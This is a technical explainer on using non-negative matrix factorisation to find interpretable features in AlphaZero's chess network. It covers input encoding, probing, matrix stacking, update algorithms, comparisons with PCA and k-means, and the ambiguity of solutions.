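# Non-negative matrix factorisation for finding interpretable features in game-playing networks

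## Game-playing networks and the activations inside them

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a table of non-negative numbers by the product of two smaller non-negative tables. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use it to rewrite a network's internal numbers as sums of a few recurring patterns that a person can inspect one at a time. Games suit the method because each pattern has a place on the board or the screen. In 2020 researchers applied NMF to an agent that plays the video game CoinRun. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues applied it to AlphaZero's chess network in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021).

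An activation is the number a network computes at one of its internal units for a given input. AlphaZero's network produces more than 300,000 activations for every chess position.

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It started with random parameters and the rules of each game, but no human games or handwritten advice on judging positions (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Its chess training took about nine hours and 44 million games. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

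### What goes in and what comes out

The network receives a position as a stack of 8 by 8 grids, called planes. Twelve planes show where the pieces are: one for each of the six piece types of the player to move, and six for the opponent. Each has a 1 on every square occupied by that type of piece and a 0 elsewhere. Two more planes record whether the position has occurred before. The input includes these 14 planes for the current position and each of the previous seven, making 112. Seven more planes give the side to move, castling rights, move number and number of moves without progress, for a total of 119.

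The encoding always presents the board from the perspective of the side to move. When it is Black's turn, it flips the board horizontally and vertically, so the square the network handles as e4 is really d5. The patterns inside the network therefore concern the pieces of the side to move and those of its opponent, rather than White's and Black's, and anyone who draws an activation on a chessboard has to account for the flip.

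The network has two outputs. The policy head produces a probability for each of 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 conceivable moves. For each square a piece might leave, there are 56 queen-like moves (eight directions, up to seven squares each), 8 knight moves and 9 ways for a pawn to promote to a knight, bishop or rook. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. The value head produces a single number v, the expected result of the game, where a loss is −1, a draw 0 and a win +1.

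AlphaZero does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which follows hundreds of lines of play from the current position and at each step favours moves that have a high probability, lead to positions of high value and have had few visits so far. In match play it then chooses the most visited move. Training pulls the network towards what the search found. With r for the result of a self-play game, π for the share of visits that the search gave each move, and p for the network's move probabilities, training reduces

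(r − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The network thus learns to guess in one pass what the search would have concluded after many.

McGrath and colleagues study the network without the search. They describe their aim as capturing the "intuitive" side of the play, as opposed to calculation. The network alone is a much weaker player than the superhuman combination of network and search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament among chess programs in which AlphaZero had an Elo rating of 2470 with 400 search simulations per move, 1992 with the value network alone and 1777 with the policy network alone. These ratings are specific to that tournament and do not translate directly into human ones, but a 478-point deficit, like the value network's, corresponds to an expected score of about 6%.

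### Why a self-taught network is a telling case

Before AlphaZero, researchers had found human-like concepts inside networks, such as single units in an image classifier that respond to snow or to mountain tops. These concepts may have come from the training data, since the networks learned from human data and the classifiers learned categories that people chose. McGrath and colleagues add that none of the networks in their examples outperformed people, and that simpler systems may be easier to interpret.

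AlphaZero mostly avoids this problem because it trained on no human games, and its training objective doesn't reward human-like play or activations. If its activations still line up with ideas from chess books, the most likely source is the game itself, and similar findings in other strong networks become more believable. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) still describes AlphaZero as an ideal independent test for this reason. The test isn't fully independent, since the designers built the grid of the board and the rules of movement into the inputs and outputs. But those are facts about chess, and knowing them doesn't give a beginner concepts such as king safety.

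Leela Chess Zero has overtaken AlphaZero as the strongest network of its kind, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025). Leela is an open-source engine that, like AlphaZero, learns from self-play guided by search. The version analysed in the paper is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, and handles each of the 64 squares as a separate token. Outsiders can download Leela and examine its internals, which they cannot do with AlphaZero because DeepMind has not released its weights. The AlphaZero team has, however, published a browsable set of factorisation results.

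### Blocks, channels and the ReLU

A stack of convolutional layers connects the input to the output. A convolution slides a small filter over the board. At each square, the filter multiplies each number in the surrounding 3 by 3 neighbourhood, across all incoming planes, by a learned weight and adds up the products. Applying one filter to all 64 squares produces an 8 by 8 grid called a channel. AlphaZero uses 256 filters in each convolution, producing 256 channels.

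A block is two such convolutions plus a shortcut around them. McGrath and colleagues count 20 blocks and treat each as one layer. The Chessprogramming wiki instead describes the tower as one plain convolution followed by 19 blocks with shortcuts, which would explain why the formula below starts at the second layer. Each block outputs 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations. Each of the 64 squares therefore has a list of 256 numbers, one from each channel, called the square's activation vector.

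Write z^l for all the activations after block l. Then

z^l = ReLU( z^(l−1) + g^l(z^(l−1)) )

The shortcut term z^(l−1) carries the previous block's activations forward unchanged, and the two convolutions compute a correction, g^l, that is added to them. The block then applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. If an activation was 2 after the previous block, a correction of +1.5 makes it 3.5, while a correction of −3 gives a sum of −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Because ReLU comes last, no activation leaving a block can be negative. AlphaZero also caps activations at 15 for stability, so all 16,384 numbers lie between 0 and 15.

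NMF accepts only non-negative numbers, and it can run directly on AlphaZero's activations because the outer ReLU makes them non-negative. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the work, gives a shorter formula without the outer ReLU, but the 2021 version gives the full formula and states that the activations are non-negative. Some other game networks have negative activations. A LessWrong post, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, describes an agent whose network marks the regions it is heading for with strongly negative activations, which move towards zero as the agent collects the objects there.

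The formula also means that information tends to stay where it was, because the shortcut copies each activation to the same square and channel of the next block. McGrath and colleagues followed one activation at e4 that is associated with a pair of opposing central pawns, and found that it had much the same role in all 20 blocks. A neighbouring channel at the same square was associated with an enemy light-squared bishop in the centre in the first block, with an enemy pawn on e4 in later blocks, and with a knight on c3 attacking e4 by the end. Information also spreads across the board gradually, since each convolution reaches only one square in every direction, so the network needs several blocks to compute a bishop's path across the whole board.

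### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "an enemy bishop attacks this square". The simplest hypothesis is that each feature has its own channel. A more general hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed set of weights over the 256 channels. The further a square's activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present at that square. A single channel is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the other 255 are 0.

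An example with two channels shows why the general version might be needed. Suppose one channel is high when a bishop or a queen stands on a square, and the other is high when a rook or a queen does. A queen raises both channels, while a bishop or a rook raises only one, so the direction that combines the two channels picks out queens. Someone who read the channels one by one would report two detectors that each mix two kinds of piece, and would miss the queen detector.

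McGrath and colleagues took 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games and computed the covariance between single activations in AlphaZero's first block and the pieces on the board. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Some activations at e4 covary with a bishop or queen on particular squares, and others with a rook or queen. Channel 91 is high both for a bishop or queen on d5 and for a rook or queen on e3, two patterns with no obvious common name. Covariance also picks up pieces that merely tend to appear in the same positions. For example, rooks on their starting squares covary with one detector because its pattern occurs mostly in openings. But the double pattern in channel 91 is hard to explain this way.

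Single channels are the right units in some networks but not in others. In an earlier agent that looked for cheese in a maze, researchers found individual "cheese channels" that they could switch off. The agent in *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which had several targets, had no such channels. A method that looks for directions has the advantage that it can also find single channels.

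A further assumption is that directions are enough to represent a network's concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) represent each chess concept as a vector in AlphaZero's activation space. They call this a strong assumption with a surprising amount of evidence behind it, and accept that they may miss concepts stored in some other way. A well-known result on the board game Othello at first cast doubt on the assumption. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the first researchers to look for the state of the board inside an Othello-playing network failed with linear methods and succeeded only with non-linear ones, which got the error as low as 1.7%. A later team found the board with linear methods, which showed that the network had represented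 it as directions after all.

### Probing, and what it cannot find

Researchers usually look for a feature by choosing a human-defined concept in advance and training a probe, a simple model that predicts the concept from a network's activations. The network is left unchanged. If the probe does well on positions it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the concept in a form that a simple model can use.

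McGrath and colleagues had an unusually good supply of concepts. Version 8 of Stockfish scores a position by adding up handwritten sub-functions for material, mobility, king safety, threats and so on, and each of these can serve as a target. To them the team added 116 concepts of its own, among them forks, pins, contested files and many details of pawn structure. For a concept with value c, the probe predicts w·z + b from the 16,384 activations z of a block, and training picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise

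average of (w·z + b − c)² + λ Σ|w|

The second term pushes most of the weights to zero. Without it, a probe could fit almost anything, because it has so many activations to choose from. For yes-or-no concepts, the team used a logistic version of the same model. The positions, up to 100,000 for training and 30,000 for testing, came from a database of human games. The team also trained control probes on the raw input, on an untrained network and on random targets.

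Probes could predict many concepts from the network's activations. A probe on the tenth block of a well-trained network could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's total score. Accuracy on whether the opponent threatens mate in one rose throughout the network. Accuracy on Stockfish's "threats" score peaked early and then fell, perhaps because the network had already used the information and no longer needed it. Probes could barely predict some concepts, many of them about pawns.

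A probe with a good score may be detecting something that merely correlates with the concept, and its success does not show that the network uses the information to choose a move. A poor score does not show that the network lacks the concept, because the penalty on weights can make a probe ignore squares where a queen can rarely be captured, even if the network tracks captures on every square.

A bigger problem than interpreting a probe's results is that a probe can only find a concept that somebody thought to define. McGrath and colleagues say that their approach risks "overlooking anything we have not included in our concept set", and their own results suggest that this happened. For most concepts, probe accuracy rises through the early blocks and is flat or falling after about the tenth, halfway through AlphaZero's tower. Either the later blocks mainly select moves or they compute things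 that are not in the concept set. The 2022 version of the paper concludes that the set covers only the earlier part of the network.

A probe's errors can hint at what lies outside the list. Among the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong, the team found twelve in which it was too favourable to White, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen. Stockfish handles such exchanges in its search, while AlphaZero's network apparently has to take some account of them itself. But this discovery still began from a human concept and stayed close to it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) argue that studying what a machine knows in terms of what people know is a bias that limits what anyone can find. Their objection seems right for a player stronger than any human.

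The alternative is an unsupervised method, one that works without labels. NMF needs only the activations themselves, and the naming comes afterwards.

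## Stacking activations from many positions into one matrix

NMF needs a matrix, a flat table with rows and columns. A block of AlphaZero's network instead outputs an 8 by 8 by 256 array for every position, so anyone who wants to factorise its activations has to rearrange them first. McGrath and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. Pick N positions at random and run the network on each. The team used N = 10,000.
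2. Keep the output of one block, an 8 × 8 × 256 array for each position.
3. Flatten each array into 64 rows of 256 numbers. Each row is the activation vector of one square.
4. Stack the rows of all the positions on top of one another.

The result has 10,000 × 64 = 640,000 rows and 256 columns, or about 164 million activations. With invented numbers, it looks like this:

| Row | Position | Square | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | … | Channel 256 |
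|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a1 | 0 | 2.1 | … | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | b1 | 1.3 | 0 | … | 0 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 64 | 1 | h8 | 0 | 0.7 | … | 3.2 |
| 65 | 2 | a1 | 0 | 1.9 | … | 0.4 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 640,000 | 10,000 | h8 | 0.2 | 0 | … | 5.0 |

The first three columns are labels, and the factorisation uses only the activations. An analyst who knows the row order can match the labels to the rows afterwards. If the squares are numbered rank by rank from a1 (1) to h8 (64), e4 is square 29, and its row for position n is 64(n − 1) + 29.

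McGrath and colleagues factorised a separate matrix for each of the 20 blocks. A feature vector from block 3 therefore has no built-in counterpart in block 4, even though the shortcuts carry many activations from one to the next. This makes it hard to trace a feature through the network. They call for methods that relate the obscure features of late blocks to the better understood ones of early blocks.

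### From photographs to chess positions

The layout comes from work on image classifiers, which are also convolutional networks that produce a grid of activation vectors. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, ran a classifier on small sets of related photographs and stacked the activation vectors from every position in every photograph. They then applied NMF and drew each feature's coefficients as a heat map over each photograph.

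The heat maps picked out objects and their parts. In photographs of a gymnast, a single feature covered most of her body. With two features, one covered her midsection and the other her limbs. Adding a third separated her arms from her legs, and a fourth picked out the beam. The method also found the parts of the Taj Mahal in five photographs, although the classifier had no category for the building. In a larger test on 20 classes of object, Collins and colleagues used one feature per class to draw a box around the object. After they sharpened the heat maps, the box was right 43.5% of the time on average, against 42.0% for the best earlier method in their comparison. So, at least for whole objects, the features matched labels that people had made independently.

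Collins and colleagues knew of no earlier work that applied NMF to the activations of a trained network, but *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, published in March 2018, also did so, for a different purpose. It presents tools for exploring what the image classifier GoogLeNet detects in a photograph, and it used NMF to reduce hundreds of channels, too many for a person to look through, to a handful of groups. The matrix held the activations of only one photograph, with one row per place and one column per channel. The groups were therefore specific to that photograph, and according to the article, reusing them on another would not be effective.

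McGrath and colleagues cite *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* as a precedent, but unlike that work, they factorise many inputs together in one matrix. Feature 5 is therefore the same direction in channel space for every position, so someone who thinks it marks squares attacked by the opponent can test the idea on thousands of boards. If they had factorised each position separately, feature 5 in one position would have been unrelated to feature 5 in the next.

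*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also partly addresses the problem of separate blocks. Its method splits each activation in an earlier layer into several entries, according to how much that activation contributes to each group in a later layer, and then factorises the enlarged matrix. The earlier groups then tend to feed into particular later ones. The article notes that this may not be the best way to do it.

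### What the layout assumes

NMF approximates every row as a sum of the same few feature vectors, in different amounts. Stacking therefore assumes that one set of feature vectors suits all 64 squares. This is reasonable for a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere. A channel that responds to a knight on c3 with a pawn in front of it will respond to the same arrangement with the knight on f6. The edge of the board is a partial exception, since squares there have fewer neighbours.

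The factorisation does not use any information about where a row came from. Collins and colleagues call such a matrix a "bag of features" because its rows can be shuffled without affecting the result. For AlphaZero, this means the procedure does not take into account that e4 is next to e5, or that rows 1 to 64 belong to the same game. If a feature's coefficients form a diagonal across the board, the diagonal must come from the network's activations, because NMF is not biased towards diagonals or any other shape.

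The features can still depend on the rest of the board, because information spreads up to two squares per block. By about the fourth block, the activation vector of a1 can depend on a piece on h8. But a relation between distant pieces can only appear in a feature if the network has already encoded it in the vector of a single square.

The alternative is to use one row per position, with all 16,384 activations side by side. McGrath and colleagues' probes use this layout, which suits a concept such as king safety that has one value for the whole board. With NMF, it would tie every feature to fixed squares. "An enemy bishop attacks e4" and "an enemy bishop attacks d5" would be unrelated patterns in different columns, and the factorisation would need up to 64 features to express what one stacked feature expresses. There would also be much less data for each estimated value. A whole-board feature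 has 16,384 entries to estimate from 10,000 rows, while a stacked feature has 256 entries to estimate from 640,000 rows. Those 640,000 rows overlap a lot in content, so the real advantage is smaller than the difference in counts, but still large.

A third option is to keep one vector per place but take only one place from each input. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) did this with images, choosing the place at random, to get a representative sample without running out of memory. For AlphaZero, the same 640,000 rows would come from 640,000 positions instead of 10,000, with far more variety. The image study also left out the outermost ring of places to avoid distortions at the border. This would be a bad idea in chess, because the outermost ring contains 28 of the 64 squares, including the starting squares of both kings and all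 four rooks.

### Which positions go in

The feature vectors describe the network's activations on a particular sample, and a different sample can give different features. For example, when Collins and colleagues factorised photographs of motorbikes, one feature marked people, because people appeared in 60% of the photographs. They also warn that with only one feature, the factorisation may pick out the background instead of the object.

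For chess, the main choice is whose games to use. McGrath and colleagues describe the 10,000 inputs for NMF only as randomly selected, but their probes and covariance study both used human games. Positions from AlphaZero's own training games would include stranger openings than grandmaster play, because the program chose its early moves partly at random to make the games more varied. They would also include few hopeless endgames, because in 80% of games a side resigned once its expected score fell to 5% or less. Either source is acceptable, but features from human games describe how the network represents the positions that humans reach.

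Selecting positions for a purpose can skew the sample in ways that are hard to predict. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) wanted positions in which Leela would have to think ahead, so from 900,000 chess puzzles they kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. In 83% of these, the first move and the opponent's reply landed on the same square, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. This is probably because hard puzzles often begin with a sacrifice, which the opponent then captures. Jenner and colleagues did not use NMF, but running it on their puzzles would probably make features related to sacrifices unusually prominent.

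Near-duplicates are another problem. Successive positions in a game differ by one move, so most of their activation vectors are probably very similar. AlphaZero's training used at most about 30 positions from each game for this reason. If an analyst took every position from 125 games of 80 moves (counting each player's move separately), the matrix would have 640,000 rows, the same as one built from one position from each of 10,000 games, but it would cover far fewer kinds of position. For the probes, McGrath and colleagues deleted exact duplicates. This removes repeats of the starting position, which appears in every game, but not positions that are merely similar.

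Rare situations are harder to handle. NMF minimises the sum of squared errors over all rows, so a pattern counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose a feature is present on one square in one position out of 200, which amounts to 50 of the 640,000 rows. If leaving it out adds 100 to the squared error of each of those rows, the total error rises by 5,000. An uninteresting feature that reduces the squared error of every row by 0.01 lowers the total by 6,400, so the minimisation favours it when there is room for only one of the two. A bigger random sample won't help, because both amounts grow at the same rate.

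The team could balance the data for its probes by using equal numbers of positions with and without a yes-or-no concept, but NMF uses no labels, so its data can't be balanced this way. An analyst could add positions with, say, a pawn about to promote, but would have to decide in advance that promotion matters, and NMF was meant to avoid such decisions. If NMF finds no feature for a rare motif, that is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks one.

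### Channels with large values

The squared error also gives more weight to channels with large activations. Underestimating an activation of 10 by 10% adds 1 to the error, while missing an activation of 0.5 completely adds only 0.25. AlphaZero's cap of 15 on activations limits how far a single channel can dominate, but the imbalance can still be large, and McGrath and colleagues' formula does not correct for it.

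Dividing each channel by its typical size before the factorisation would give the channels more equal weight. This keeps the numbers non-negative, whereas subtracting each channel's average, a common step in other methods, would make some of them negative. Whether rescaling helps depends on why some channels are small. The next block multiplies each activation by learned weights, so a small activation with a large weight can matter more than a large activation with a small weight. But a channel may also be small because it does very little, and then rescaling gives noise as much influence on the factorisation as everything else.

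*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* bases the choice of what to factorise on what the analyst wants to know. Factorising the activations shows what the network detected. To find out what caused a particular output, it suggests factorising attributions, which measure how much each activation contributed to that output.

### When activations can be negative

Everything so far relies on the ReLU at the end of each block, which makes the activations non-negative. Without it, some activations could be negative, and NMF can't reproduce those because sums and products of non-negative numbers are never negative. The closest it can get to an activation of −3 is 0, which leaves a squared error of 9 however many features are added.

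Stacking works the same way in the transformer versions of Leela, because they also have one activation vector per square. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers and 768 numbers per square, so 10,000 positions would give a 640,000 by 768 matrix for each layer. A newer version, BT4, has 1,024 numbers per square, according to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026).

Layer normalisation can make activations negative, which non-negative matrix factorisation does not allow. Jenner and colleagues report that Leela applies this normalisation directly to the activations passed from layer to layer. It subtracts the average of a vector from each entry and divides by the standard deviation of the entries, so some entries become negative unless all are equal. For example, (1, 2, 6) has an average of 3 and becomes roughly (−0.9, −0.5, 1.4). The network then multiplies and shifts the entries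 by learned amounts, which can still leave some negative.

The assumption of shared feature vectors may also be weaker here. A transformer applies the same weights to every square, as a convolution does, but Leela's input gives each square a code that shows which other squares a piece could reach from it. *Chessformer* (2026) describes the design of the newer Leela networks and presents each token's ability to specialise in its own square as an advantage. Some features might therefore identify a region of the board more than what is happening there.

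Replacing negative activations with zeros would delete the signal of interest in the agent that marked its targets with strongly negative activations. Adding a constant to each channel keeps all the information and makes every number non-negative, but zero then no longer means that a channel is inactive, and the feature vectors must use part of their capacity to rebuild the constant on every square. Better options are to separate the positive and negative parts, as the CoinRun researchers did with attributions, or to use semi-NMF, which *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) applied to language models and which requires only the coefficients to be non-negative. To repeat the AlphaZero procedure unchanged, an analyst could instead use one of Leela's convolutional versions, provided that its blocks end in a ReLU.

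## Factorising the matrix into feature vectors and coefficients

Call the stacked 640,000 by 256 matrix Z. NMF looks for two smaller matrices, Ω and F, whose product is as close to Z as possible:

minimise ‖Z − ΩF‖² subject to Ω ≥ 0 and F ≥ 0

The quantity ‖Z − ΩF‖² is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the activations and their approximations. The two inequalities mean that no entry of Ω or F can be negative.

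F has K rows and 256 columns, and each row is a feature vector. Ω has 640,000 rows and K columns. Its entries are the coefficients, the amounts of each feature vector that go into rebuilding each square. For one square with activation vector z, the approximation is

z ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + ω_K f_K

McGrath and colleagues used K = 36, so F has 9,216 entries and Ω has about 23 million, roughly a seventh as many as Z. Their paper gives the dimensions of F as K by 256 but calls its columns the feature vectors. This must be a mistake, because a column of that matrix has only K entries and a feature vector has 256.

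### Why sums without subtraction tend to give parts

Gillis (2014), in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, credits Paatero and Tapper with introducing NMF in 1994. One early use was in analytical chemistry, where a sample's spectrum is roughly a sum of its components' spectra, and no component can be present in a negative amount. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, trace related ideas in geoscience back to the 1960s.

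The method became popular after Lee and Seung published an article about it in *Nature* in 1999. They factorised photographs of faces, and the features looked like parts of faces, such as eyes, noses and lips. Fu and colleagues got a similar result with 13,232 photographs and 49 features.

The factorisation produces parts because it doesn't allow subtraction. Once a feature has added something to a reconstruction, no other feature can remove it. A feature that included a moustache would add one to every face reconstructed with it, so a feature used for many faces should contain only what those faces share. A method that allows subtraction could instead start from a whole face with a moustache and subtract the moustache where it doesn't belong.

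The same reasoning applies to activations. If channel 7 is 0 on some square and the reconstruction of that square is exact, every feature with a positive coefficient there must have a 0 in channel 7. Each zero that AlphaZero's ReLUs produce therefore restricts which features can be present.

### A worked example

Take a network with three channels and two features, f₁ = (1, 0, 1) and f₂ = (0, 1, 1). For concreteness, let f₁ mean "a bishop attacks this square" and f₂ "a rook attacks this square". Channel 1 responds only to the bishop, channel 2 only to the rook, and channel 3 to both. Three squares might then look like this:

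| Activation vector | Coefficient of f₁ | Coefficient of f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 3, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| (2, 3, 5) | 2 | 3 |

The last row is 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 3, 5). All three reconstructions are exact, so the error is 0.

A feature's coefficient depends on the other features as well as on how well the row lines up with that feature. The row (2, 0, 2) overlaps with f₂ in channel 3, and their dot product is 2, but the coefficient of f₂ is 0 because f₁ already accounts for all of the row's activation in that channel. Adding or removing a feature can therefore change the coefficients of the others.

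To analyse a position that was not in the original sample, McGrath and colleagues keep F fixed and solve only for the new coefficients. With Z′ for the 64 by 256 matrix of the new position, the problem is

minimise ‖Z′ − ΩF‖² subject to Ω ≥ 0

Each square gives a separate, easy problem with K unknowns. As long as no feature vector is a linear combination of the others, each problem has a single solution that does not depend on where the algorithm starts.

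Suppose a new square has the activation vector (1, 0, 0). Channel 1 is active without channel 3, and neither feature can produce this pattern. Ordinary least squares, which allows negative values, gives the coefficients (2/3, −1/3). The reconstruction is (2/3, −1/3, 1/3), with a squared error of 1/3. But this reconstruction uses −1/3 of a rook attack, which has no obvious meaning, and contains a negative activation, which the network cannot produce.

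The best non-negative coefficients are (1/2, 0), which give the reconstruction (1/2, 0, 1/2) and a squared error of 1/2. Any positive amount of f₂ would increase the error, since channel 2 is already right and channel 3 is already too high. Replacing the −1/3 in the ordinary solution with 0 would give the coefficients (2/3, 0), with a higher squared error of 5/9.

This square would appear on a coefficient map as a bishop attack of strength 1/2, although its activations match the bishop pattern poorly. The row's squared length is 1, so the error of 1/2 leaves half of it unexplained. Analysts reading a coefficient map should therefore also check the error on each square.

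### How the algorithms work

Finding Ω and F together is much harder than finding Ω alone, because the error is convex in each matrix separately (so any local minimum is a global one) but not in both at once. For example, if Z is a 1 by 1 matrix with value 1, then Ω = 2 with F = 1/2 and Ω = 1/2 with F = 2 are both exact solutions. Halfway between them, Ω and F are both 1.25, so their product is about 1.56 and the error is about 0.32. If the error were convex in both matrices together, the point halfway between two exact solutions would also be exact.

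Most algorithms therefore improve one matrix at a time. Alternating non-negative least squares, the first method proposed for NMF according to *Descent methods for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2008), goes as follows:

1. Fill F with non-negative starting values, usually random ones.
2. Keep F fixed and find the best non-negative Ω.
3. Keep Ω fixed and find the best non-negative F.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error hardly falls any more.

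For AlphaZero, step 2 splits into 640,000 separate problems, one per square, and step 3 into 256, one per channel. Each problem has K unknowns. The error never rises, because each step finds the best matrix with the other held fixed. In the limit, the method reaches a stationary point, where no small change to a single matrix improves the fit.

Lee and Seung (2001), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, proposed a simpler method that multiplies every entry by a correction factor:

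Ω ← Ω × (ZFᵀ) / (ΩFFᵀ)

F ← F × (ΩᵀZ) / (ΩᵀΩF)

The superscript T means that rows and columns are swapped, and the multiplication and division outside the brackets are entry by entry. The numerator measures how well the features match the real activations, and the denominator measures how well they match the current reconstruction. If the reconstruction contains too little of a feature, the ratio is above 1 and the coefficient grows, while too much of the feature makes it shrink. No entry can become negative, because the method only multiplies non-negative numbers.

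For the row (2, 3, 5), with the two features held fixed and both coefficients starting at 1, the initial reconstruction is (1, 1, 2) and the error is 14. The numerators are 7 and 8 and both denominators are 3, so the coefficients become 7/3 and 8/3, and the error falls to 0.22. After another update they are about 2.23 and 2.78, with an error of 0.10. Further updates move them towards the correct values, (2, 3).

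Lee and Seung proved that these updates never increase the error. For each update, they construct a simpler, bowl-shaped function that equals the error at the current values and is nowhere below it. The update moves to the bottom of this bowl, where the error is no higher than the bowl and therefore no higher than it was before the update.

An entry that is exactly 0 stays 0, because multiplying it by any correction factor gives 0. If the coefficients for (2, 3, 5) start at (1, 0) instead of (1, 1), they become (3.5, 0) and stay there with an error of 13.5, although a perfect solution exists. Lee and Seung described their updates as certain to reach at least a local optimum, but Gillis explains that, because of these zeros, the updates may not reach even a stationary point. The usual remedies are to keep every entry slightly above 0, or to reset a zero to a small positive number when increasing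 it would lower the error.

The updates are popular anyway because they take a few lines of code and consist mainly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. Collins and colleagues used them on activations from more than 6,000 photographs at once, with five features, and needed less than a millisecond per photograph. In describing their method, McGrath and colleagues state the minimisation problem but do not name an algorithm, so anyone repeating the work has to choose one.

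Both methods tend to produce many exact zeros. At a stationary point, every entry is either 0 or at a value where a small change in either direction would not lower the error. If an entry's best unconstrained value would be negative, as with the −1/3 above, the constraint sets the entry to 0. A typical square should therefore use only some of the K features, even though the objective has no sparsity term.

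### Principal component analysis and k-means on the same rows

Principal component analysis (PCA) also approximates a matrix by the product of two smaller ones, but it allows negative numbers and requires its directions to be at right angles. Clustering by k-means assigns each row to one of K groups and replaces it with the group's average. *Introduction to Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis, 2017) describes k-means as a factorisation in which each data point has a single non-zero coefficient, which must equal 1.

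Here are the results for the three rows of the worked example, with K = 2. PCA normally subtracts each channel's average first, but the table leaves out this step so that all three methods approximate the same matrix.

| Method | Vectors | Coefficients for (2, 0, 2), (0, 3, 3) and (2, 3, 5) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) | (2, 0), (0, 3), (2, 3) | 0 |
| PCA | (0.29, 0.52, 0.81) and (0.77, −0.63, 0.14) | (2.18, 1.80), (3.98, −1.48), (6.16, 0.32) | 0 |
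| k-means | (2, 0, 2) and (1, 3, 4) | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) | 4 |

PCA fits the rows perfectly, but its directions are hard to name. The first is a blend of bishop and rook, and the second is roughly bishop minus rook. To rebuild (2, 0, 2), PCA adds 1.13 to channel 2 with the first direction and subtracts it with the second. Collins and colleagues give this kind of cancellation as their reason for preferring NMF. PCA's directions must also be at right angles, but the angle between f₁ and f₂ is 60 degrees, so PCA could never return both, however much data it had.

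PCA would be the better choice, though, if the aim were only to compress the activations. When the averages are not subtracted, its error for any K is at most that of NMF, because it solves the same problem with fewer restrictions. An efficient algorithm can also always find its best solution, because every local minimum is a global one.

K-means cannot represent the third square, which both pieces attack, as the sum of two groups, so it groups that square with the rook square and represents both by their average. With K = 3, the third square would get its own group and the fit would be perfect, but nothing would show that this group combines the other two. Collins and colleagues describe NMF as a kind of clustering, with each feature vector at the centre of a cluster. This description works well for photographs where each place belongs to one object, but a chess square usually has several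 properties at once, such as the piece on it and the pieces attacking it, so sums suit it better than groups. Sparse autoencoders also represent activations as sums of features, but usually use far more features than NMF.

### When several factorisations fit equally well

The solution in the worked example is the only one with zero error, apart from two harmless ambiguities in the scale and order of the features. Multiplying f₁ by 10 and dividing all its coefficients by 10 leaves the product ΩF unchanged. A coefficient of 2 for one feature and 1 for another therefore doesn't mean that the first is twice as strong, unless the analyst has put the feature vectors on a common scale, for example by giving each a length of 1. Comparing one feature's coefficients across squares is always safe. The order of the features is arbitrary, so feature 5 in one run may be feature 17 in the next.

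A more serious ambiguity appears if the three squares are instead

(2, 1, 3), (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1, 2).

The features f₁ and f₂ rebuild the three vectors exactly, with coefficients (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1). The vectors g₁ = (2, 1, 3) and g₂ = (1, 2, 3) also rebuild them exactly, with coefficients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/3, 1/3). Both factorisations are non-negative and have an error of 0, so they are equally good under the objective. But g₁ would represent a bishop attack with half as much rook attack mixed in, and someone looking at its coefficient maps might give it a misleading name or none at all.

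In these examples, channel 3 is always the sum of the other two, so the direction of a row depends only on the ratio of channel 1 to channel 3. This ratio is 1 for f₁ and 0 for f₂, and non-negative vectors cannot fall outside that range. The ambiguous rows have ratios of 2/3, 1/3 and 1/2. Any pair of vectors works if one has a ratio of at least 2/3 and the other of at most 1/3, so there are infinitely many solutions. The original rows have ratios of 1, 0 and 0.4, so only the directions of f₁ and f₂ work.

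So the method recovers the bishop and the rook when each sometimes attacks alone. If the two always occur together, it may return mixtures.

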